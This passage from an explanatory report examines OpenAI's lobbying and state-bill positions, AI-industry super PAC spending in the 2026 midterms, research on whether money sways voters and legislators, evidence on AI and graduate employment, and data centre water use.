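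It is hard to know how much the employees' objections influenced the change. Experts had already told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI gave up little by abandoning it. Still, the company could have stayed neutral on SB 315, but it supported the bill, which would put outside auditors in its offices.

The charge that OpenAI sought immunity is therefore mostly right about the spring of 2026 but was out of date by August. OpenAI backed a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits over mass-casualty misuse, with a narrow exception for recklessness. Suppose a company tests a model carelessly, fails to notice that it gives good instructions for making nerve gas, and 200 people die. Carelessness is usually negligence rather than recklessness, so the families would probably have had to show that the company knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. But OpenAI switched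 to the stricter bill about three months before the students entered the Gallup Building, and its June agenda does not ask for a liability shield.

The Illinois bill was one reason for suspicion, and a California ballot initiative on AI and child safety was another. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined other organisations in urging OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. EPIC said it would limit families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, thinks public fear has made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule, and that their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's seat". She may well be right about the motive, but an audit requirement binds OpenAI whatever its reasons for supporting it.

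### What OpenAI spends on lobbying

OpenAI reported spending $890,000 on federal lobbying in the last three months of 2025. Its *Lobbying Report* lists contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House, and the departments of Commerce and Labor, on subjects that include copyright, cybersecurity and privacy. Ithildin, an unofficial online tracker, gives $560,000, $620,000 and $920,000 for the earlier quarters, which would bring the year's total to $2.99 million. The tracker is a weak source, but its fourth-quarter figure matches the official form, and its figures for the first two quarters fit the near-doubling of OpenAI's spending from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The rise from the second half of 2025 was only about 23 per cent.

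Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in both periods. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that it spent $3.1 million in 2025. Meta spent $26.29 million that year, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The quarterly figures for 2026 below also draw on Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), on Fortune (2026) for Meta's first quarter, and on the reform group Issue One for Anthropic's second quarter.

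| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.99m | $1.02m | $1.2m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $1.6m | $1.97m |
| Meta | $26.29m | $7.1m | $5.99m |

Meta spent about six times as much as OpenAI on lobbying in the first half of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent another $5.9 million between July and September. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the same three months, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter. POGO, a government watchdog, seems to count more than the companies do, since their own totals for April to June add up to only about $4.4 million. The increase is clear enough, but POGO's figure can't be compared directly with the companies' own totals.

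The lobbying totals show how hard a company is trying to influence the federal government, but they show very little about what it wants, because lobbyists have to name the subjects they discussed but not the side they took. Anthropic outspent OpenAI while opposing the Illinois liability shield and supporting a stricter bill, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, can't have been quite right when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". OpenAI's federal report doesn't show what it spent on either Illinois bill. The totals also exclude Greg Brockman's political donations, which OpenAI describes as personal.

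## Does AI money buy politicians?

Taken literally, the signs that read "OpenAI bought my Senator" were probably wrong. OpenAI says it has given no money to any candidate or super PAC. Its president helped fund the super PAC network Leading the Future, but the main Senate candidates the network helped do not appear to have been senators. The students' case is stronger than their slogan, though, because OpenAI's ties to the network are closer than it readily admits, and a rich donor can influence a senator without changing the result of an election.

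### OpenAI's money or Greg Brockman's

On 1 June, ten weeks before the sit-in, OpenAI published a post titled *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no political committee funded by its employees. It acknowledged that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future, but said they did so "in a personal capacity". It also said it neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations".

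The limited information in the federal filings fits this account. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's online tracker of political spending, records that the Brockmans each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. These four people gave about $75 million of the roughly $76 million that the network's super PACs raised, with about a third of the total coming from the Brockmans.

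They had originally promised $50 million. In June, Brockman told colleagues on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to the New York Times report that Yildirim summarises. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff. By July, some employees had donated a total of more than $200,000 to a super PAC that opposed Leading the Future. The Times reported Brockman's decision only on 30 September, so in August the students had good reason to expect another $25 million.

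OpenAI's statement does not mention Chris Lehane, who was one of several people to advise on setting up Leading the Future and Build American AI. Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe he also picked Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative, to run the network alongside the Republican consultant Zac Moffat. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI says the founders consulted Lehane at the start and that he is not involved now. Even so, because another executive helped design the network, it is hard to see it as one executive's private interest.

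Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text message in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

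Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as other people did. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called the network's spending "OpenAI money". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report from a group that wants stricter campaign finance law, names OpenAI itself among donors who together gave more than $180 million to industry groups, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's denial. A gift from OpenAI to one of the super PACs should appear in federal filings, and the largest gifts in White's tracker all came from individuals. But Build American AI keeps its donors secret, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI gave to it. The shorthand also doesn't explain why Leamer thought the funders had a say.

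The network's positions suggest that OpenAI had some influence over it but not control. Build American AI followed OpenAI in endorsing SB 315, the stricter Illinois bill, and Leading the Future came to support New York's RAISE Act. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports that Build American AI was still criticising SB 315's requirement for outside audits on 28 May, about two weeks after OpenAI endorsed the bill. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm is more hostile to state laws, gave twice as much as the Brockmans, and the network seems to have tried to satisfy both sets of donors.

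### Pledged, raised and spent

Published figures for the size of Leading the Future range from under $40 million to $200 million, mostly because they count different things. Common Dreams reported a projection of $200 million in spending, which may have started as a total for two opposing networks, since CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives a similar figure for their combined fundraising. NOTUS noted that Leading the Future's own total for 2025 includes affiliated non-profits. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) and White's tracker use federal filings instead. The tracker, which supplies the last two figures below, gives $80.8 million as the total raised, but it seems to count a $5 million transfer within the network twice.

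| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $200m | What Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, said they had raised between them by mid-2026 |
| $125m | What Leading the Future said it and its affiliates, including non-profits, raised in 2025 |
| $50.8m | What the network's super PACs reported raising in 2025 |
| About $76m | What they reported raising over the whole election cycle |
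| $37.6m | What they reported spending for or against candidates |

Part of the 2025 gap was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz made the second of their two payments in February 2026, and the Brockmans never made theirs.

The network therefore spent about half of what it raised on supporting or opposing candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had just over $20 million left after the election, so about $18 million went on staff, consultants and anything else. Much of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

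### Which senators?

Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. In October 2026 a third arm, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who favour data centres. Half of the $37.6 million went to supporting Republicans, 28 per cent to supporting Democrats, and 22 per cent to opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York.

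In the spring, Fox News reported that the network would spend $2 million on Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. It backed Julia Letlow and Kevin Hern, both House members, and Kurt Alme, a former federal prosecutor. All three were Republicans endorsed by President Trump, and none was yet a senator. The network later spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate in South Carolina. Neither Stan nor White describes her as a sitting senator. A sitting senator could be among the smaller beneficiaries, since the network spent in 50 races, but none appears among the eight largest.

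Other AI groups did support sitting senators. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, spent $810,000 on Susan Collins of Maine, and AI groups spent $81,000 on Roger Marshall of Kansas. Ricketts won, and the other two lost.

Senators also received direct donations. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists nine sitting senators from both parties who took a total of about $1.1 million from donors linked to AI companies. The largest sum, $231,300, went to Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican. In 2025 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, donated $7,000 to a fundraising committee for Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. That is a trivial amount in a Senate campaign and unlikely to have bought his support.

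### The rival network

Public First formed in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future and wants stricter safeguards. It consists of a non-profit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for each party and one that backs candidates from both. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the bipartisan super PAC $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

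Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition has only a limited effect, because the non-profit can spend Anthropic's money on public education and other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and it does not disclose its donors. Voters who object to secret money in politics should object to this network too, even if they agree with its policies.

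Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future accounts for slightly less than half, so "AI money" did not all support the same side. The two networks' policies are also more similar than their opposing ads suggest. Both accept some regulation. They differ most over preemption, but Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

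### The trouble with win rates

On the first night of the primaries in March, Leading the Future won all three of the Republican House contests it had entered, two in Texas and one in North Carolina. By early July, according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters. Only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, had lost.

But the record would look much the same if the money had made no difference. If each of the 26 candidates whose races were over had a 95 per cent chance of winning without help, on average 24.7 of them would win (26 × 0.95), and Leading the Future could claim 25 victories without having changed a single result. This may be close to what happened, because incumbents usually win, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that AI super PACs usually back them (Rogelberg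 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, shows how much backing favourites can inflate a win rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that in 2026 Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A favourite's win isn't evidence that the money won the seat, though supporting one can still be worthwhile for donors because it rewards a friendly legislator and makes the super PAC look powerful.

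Close races are a better test, and the AI networks largely avoided them in the autumn. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone on contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where more of the outcomes were in doubt. They sometimes spent against each other. In Illinois, Leading the Future put $1.4 million behind Jackson, and Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $1 million opposing him. Voters there may not have realised that the contest involved AI. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports that the technology groups' advertisements seldom referred to their industries and instead promised to fight Trump.

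### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him largely because his version of the act was tougher than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed. The group spent $8.2 million against him, while safety-minded super PACs spent about $19 million supporting him. According to Stan, roughly $15 million of that came from Public First.

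Bores lost even though his AI backers outspent his AI opponents by more than two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had no funding from either AI network. Leading the Future deserves little credit for Bores's defeat, because Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Like Bores, Lasher was a critic of the network, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on data centres. He said on election night that he would not take his cues from either company.

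Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the attacks backfired. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. That is possible, but $19 million of friendly advertising would also make an obscure candidate better known, and the result alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

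Leading the Future may have meant its spending as a warning to other politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal, in this case that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect the same treatment. A legislator in another state might drop an AI bill to avoid $8 million of hostile advertising. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a legislator who does so is unlikely to say why.

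### The results of 3 November

Leading the Future did badly in the few competitive general election races it entered. Darline Graham, its largest beneficiary, lost in South Carolina to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Laurie Buckhout, who had won her March primary in North Carolina with the network's support, also lost. Axios had written that the network's three victories on the night of that primary all but guaranteed "three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers". In the autumn Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout, slightly more than Leading the Future had spent on her primary.

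Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama, in the primary, but he lost in November. White's headline finding, that the crypto and AI side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because most of the money in those races came from crypto.

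The midterm results don't show that AI money is useless or that voters punish anyone who accepts it. Democrats won control of Congress, and half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) interprets the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had weakened. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that rich donors with no particular interest in AI policy also did badly. Graham might have lost without any help from the industry.

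Some signs suggest that AI itself hurt the industry's candidates. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped decide important races. But a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cited in June ranked AI only 29th in importance among 39 issues. Concern may have grown over the summer, and a data centre next door is a more immediate problem than AI policy in general. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

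### What money does to voters

One election can't show what would have happened without the money, so political scientists have looked for better comparisons. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In such experiments, a campaign contacts some voters chosen at random but not others, and researchers compare how the two groups vote or intend to vote. The average persuasive effect in general elections was about zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or a visit late in the campaign rarely changes that.

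*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), covers elections from 2000 to 2018 and concludes that television advertising does move votes, with much larger effects in lower-profile contests than in presidential ones. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels because all the candidates belong to the same party.

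These findings make the AI networks' primary spending look more worrying than their November losses. A few million dollars probably matters most in a crowded primary for an open seat, where voters have heard of few of the candidates. In a safe district, the winner of that primary usually goes to Congress.

### What money does to legislators

Donors might also hope to change how a politician votes once in office. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of them, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's position. A legislator's party, beliefs and constituents explained votes much better. Oil companies give to legislators who already support the oil industry, so a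 correlation between donations and votes is weak evidence that donations changed anyone's vote.

Donations do seem to buy access, though. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment that Kalla and Broockman ran with a political group. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, all of whom were campaign donors. It told a randomly chosen set of offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest that they were local constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

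Neither study settles the question about super PACs. Most of the research that Ansolabehere and his colleagues reviewed covered limited donations to candidates before super PACs existed. Studies of recorded votes also miss earlier influence, such as when a committee quietly drops a clause or party leaders never bring a bill to the floor. Either outcome would often be enough for a company that wanted to stop regulation.

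Fairshake is the best recent example of a super PAC getting what it wanted from Congress. It spent heavily in 2024 and claimed credit when the crypto critic Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in Ohio. A major stablecoin bill then became law. CNBC presents the law as a result of Fairshake's strategy, though Trump's election in 2024 could also explain much of it. White argues that Fairshake's power depended on legislators fearing it. They have less reason to now, because the crypto industry spent $64 million in 2026 trying to keep Brown out of the Senate and he won anyway.

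Leading the Future's spending had achieved less in Congress by the summer of 2026. Republicans had tried several times to override state AI laws and failed each time, CNBC reported in July. The network still has perhaps $20 million for future races, and the new Congress may be more receptive. But the current one kept refusing to pass the law the industry most wanted, which does not fit the students' claim that the industry had already bought its way past ordinary politics.

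### The gift to MAGA Inc.

In 2025, the Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., the same amount they gave Leading the Future. The industry has had more obvious success with the White House than with Congress. A draft of Trump's AI executive order asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, raised the industry's objections with him the night before the planned signing, according to a Politico report cited by Gizmodo. Trump postponed the order, and the version he signed in June cut the period to 30 days. The industry clearly had access to the president, but Sacks was already an ally inside the administration, and nobody has shown that donations paid for that access.

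OpenAI's $200 million contract with the Pentagon seems to date from mid-2025 and Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. from that September, which appears to rule out the suggestion in some reports that the gift led to the contract. Donors can also give in gratitude or in the hope of later favours, and OpenAI's second Pentagon deal, in February 2026, did come after the gift. But Anthropic's refusal had given the department a good reason to turn to OpenAI regardless of the gift.

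## Are the fears about jobs and water sound?

Raya Gupta said her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water. Taken literally, this means only that nobody can promise students either one. Many protesters probably mean that AI is already doing material harm or is likely to.

### The job market for new graduates

The usual figures on recent graduates' unemployment come from the New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, which defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Gaines (2026) reports in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* that their unemployment rate was 5.7 per cent in June 2026, compared with 4.1 per cent for all workers. It fell to 5.2 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest in more than a year, according to the local news report *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). In March 2019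 it was 3.6 per cent. So graduates faced a harder market than before the pandemic, but about 95 per cent of those in the labour force had work.

Many graduates had jobs that did not require a degree. The Fed put this "underemployment" at 42.5 per cent in the third quarter, and it had been rising while unemployment fell. The Fed cautions that these jobs are not always unskilled or badly paid, and some graduates soon leave them.

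Many graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work. In a 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47 per cent of recent graduates said it had already affected hiring in their field. Irene Chang, who studied engineering at Georgia Tech partly because she wanted a stable career, told Gaines that she had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews but no offers. She suspects that AI can do much of what an entry-level applicant offers. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, says most of the students he talks to believe AI is cheating them, a conclusion he considers premature. Rogelberg (2026), in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*, also argues that graduates have bigger problems than AI. An applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether software now does the job, the firm has stopped hiring, or the firm chose someone more experienced.

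### Evidence of a decline

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They analysed records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They released their latest version on 12 August, two days after the sit-in, with a summary called *No Widespread Displacement*.

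The economists ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and divided them into five groups. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

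Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth elsewhere made up for most of the decline. The 19 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. Firms hired fewer exposed young workers, which would worry a student about to graduate, but they did not dismiss such workers more often than before.

The declines were largest in jobs where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how people use AI with data on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They suggest that AI is good at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate knows, and worse at replacing what people learn on the job.

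They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. This is hard to interpret. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates in general, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what college teaches.

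Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much larger in ADP's data (13.2 percentage points) than in the American Community Survey, a large government survey (2.2 points). But the two are close for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. The Stanford result therefore seems more reliable for a student who wants an office job than for young workers as a whole.

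Government records provide separate support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses data linking employers to their workers and compares industries within each state rather than occupations. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed fifth of industries and stayed stable in less exposed ones. Again, the main cause was less hiring.

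The drop in hiring began almost immediately after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which is surprising if AI caused it. The first version of ChatGPT could not do most junior jobs, and few firms could have reorganised around it within months. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but a sudden fall then also fits several explanations unrelated to AI.

### Studies that find little

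The most recent test, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), used data up to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployment among graduates always rises in summer, when a new class starts looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without a degree. None of these comparisons showed an unusual rise in unemployment.

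Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. This check is useful because a Dallas Fed study of the same survey had found that young people's employment in exposed occupations was falling mainly because fewer people moved straight from outside the workforce into a job. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, which summarises that study, the effect on total unemployment was slight.

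These results can be consistent with Stanford's. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, so hiring of programmers could fall sharply without raising unemployment. The high underemployment rate fits this explanation, although it was also high before ChatGPT.

The survey is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses the survey's data to mid-2025, calculates that its comparison could reliably detect only a relative fall in employment of about 11 per cent or more. Its estimates for graduates alone range from a fall of about 11 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent, and none is clearly different from zero.

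Humlum has a different reason for doubt. He told Gaines that if AI replaced junior staff, the firms that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. A study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs found that entry-level headcount grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption at the firms that invested most in AI. This is evidence against the simplest version of the replacement argument. But a fast-growing firm can afford both new software and new staff, and it may take business from competitors, who then hire fewer people.

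### Other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates usually make firms hire less. Tucker estimates that this could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed their estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

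**Earlier over-hiring.** The most exposed occupations grew quickly early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by about November 2022. Over-hiring doesn't explain well why the fall then continued for more than three years. The result also barely changes when the economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

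The job market is weak for young people generally. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. Employ America notes that recent graduates already had higher unemployment than other workers before the pandemic. These are good reasons not to blame AI for the whole rise in graduate unemployment, but they are weaker objections to the Stanford study, which compares young people in different occupations.

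**Remote work** is the most serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, and beginners are harder to train from a distance. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. In a joint analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

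*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The paper also examines one large company that hired fewer inexperienced people when its offices closed. The company went back to hiring them once the offices reopened, except on teams whose members worked in different places. This is good evidence of how remote work could hurt beginners, but the 64 per cent figure doesn't cover 2025 or 2026, when AI was much more capable.

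The Stanford economists repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead. Remote work and AI may also be connected causes. David Deming, a Harvard economist who thinks remote work caused most of the fall, suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work turned routine office work into something a machine could read. If so, it made it easier for AI to take over the same jobs later.

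### What would settle it

An experiment would give AI tools to some firms at random, withhold them from similar firms, and count how many beginners each group hired. But firms choose for themselves whether to use AI, so economists have to look for patterns that only one explanation predicts.

If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should recover at firms that bring their staff back to the office. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should keep falling at those firms too, and fall fastest in the tasks where AI has improved most. The best evidence of this kind so far is the difference between uses of AI that automate work and uses that assist workers, which neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce. *How Much Labour Displacement* (2026) offers evidence against AI as the main cause, reporting that a decline in Denmark is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage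 their staff to use AI. Better records would also help, ideally covering every worker and giving both age and occupation.

Gupta's claim about jobs is literally true, but it would also have been true of most earlier generations. The evidence partly supports the claim of present harm. Fewer young people are getting into office jobs that AI can do, and AI is probably one of the reasons, but nobody has shown how large a part it plays. The evidence does not support the claim that AI has already caused a general jobs crisis among graduates. The sceptics are closer to the students on whether it will cause one in the future. Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum disagree about the present, but in July 2026 all three signed an open letter warning that AI could cause widespread job losses.

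### How data centres use water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. Warm water from the building runs through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Evaporating a litre removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that relied entirely on this method would lose about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour it used. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain and replace some of it. Many sites buy drinking water from the local utility for this cooling.

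Other data centres circulate their cooling water in a closed loop and remove the heat with fans or refrigeration. They need little water once the loop is full, but refrigeration uses more electricity, especially in hot weather.

That electricity often needs water too. Coal, gas and nuclear power stations boil water to turn their turbines, and many evaporate more water to cool the steam. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost none. A closed loop can therefore save water in the town where a data centre is located while increasing water use at a power station elsewhere.

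### A small share of the nation's water

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion gallons. The second figure is much less certain because it depends on how much of the evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs is attributed to electricity generation. Both figures cover all data centres, including those that have little to do with AI.

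Data centres consume far less water than irrigation does. The US Geological Survey estimated that irrigation consumed about 73 billion gallons a day in 2015, the year of its last full national survey of water use. At that rate, irrigation consumes as much in six hours as data centres consumed on site in all of 2023. Including the water used to generate the data centres' electricity would raise this to about three days.

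The total is growing. The same laboratory projected that the largest data centres alone would consume between 16 and 33 billion gallons a year on site by 2028. Even the higher figure is less than the country uses for irrigation in half a day. A student in a typical American city has little reason to fear that data centres will use up the country's drinking water.

### A large share of a town's

Data centres can use a large share of a town's water even if they use little of the country's. Google has had data centres in The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,000 people, since 2006. In 2021 they used about 355 million gallons of water, more than a quarter of the city's total, according to records obtained by The Oregonian. Google's use had nearly tripled in five years.

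The same amount looks much smaller when compared with farm use. Irrigated farmland in the United States receives an average of about 1.5 feet of irrigation water a year, so Google's water would irrigate about 730 acres, or a little over one square mile. The county around The Dalles has thousands of acres of cherry orchards. However, farmers usually have their own water rights and supplies, and a city can't simply pipe an orchard's water to its residents.

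The dispute in The Dalles was partly about whether residents could know these figures. When The Oregonian asked for Google's water records, the city went to court to withhold them as a trade secret, and Google paid the city's legal costs. The city gave up and released the records in December 2022. Google has since published water figures for its individual sites. OpenAI's proposed exception to disclosure for "commercial sensitivities" matters because a similar claim kept residents of The Dalles from finding out, for more than a year, how much of their water Google was using.

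In 2021 Google responded to worries about the water supply by agreeing to spend about $28.5 million on the city's water system and to transfer groundwater rights it held. This is a reasonable response where the shortage is of pipes, wells or treatment plants, but it helps much less where there isn't enough water in the river or the ground.

For that reason, location matters more than the national total. Bloomberg News found in 2025 that about two-thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 were in areas of high water stress, where people already use much of the available supply. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water on the hottest days, when households and farms need the most too. A data centre that replaces irrigated fields may reduce local demand, but one that draws on a small town's supply during a drought could force everyone else to use less.

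### Brown water in Georgia

Gupta spoke of clean water, and a data centre site can damage water quality as well as reduce supply. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made this accusation in Congress, where she showed jars of brown water. The best-known dispute of this kind is in Newton County, Georgia. A couple who live about 1,000 feet from a Meta data centre there told The New York Times in 2025 that their well had begun to fail after construction started in 2018. They said that sediment had damaged their appliances and that they could not afford a new well.

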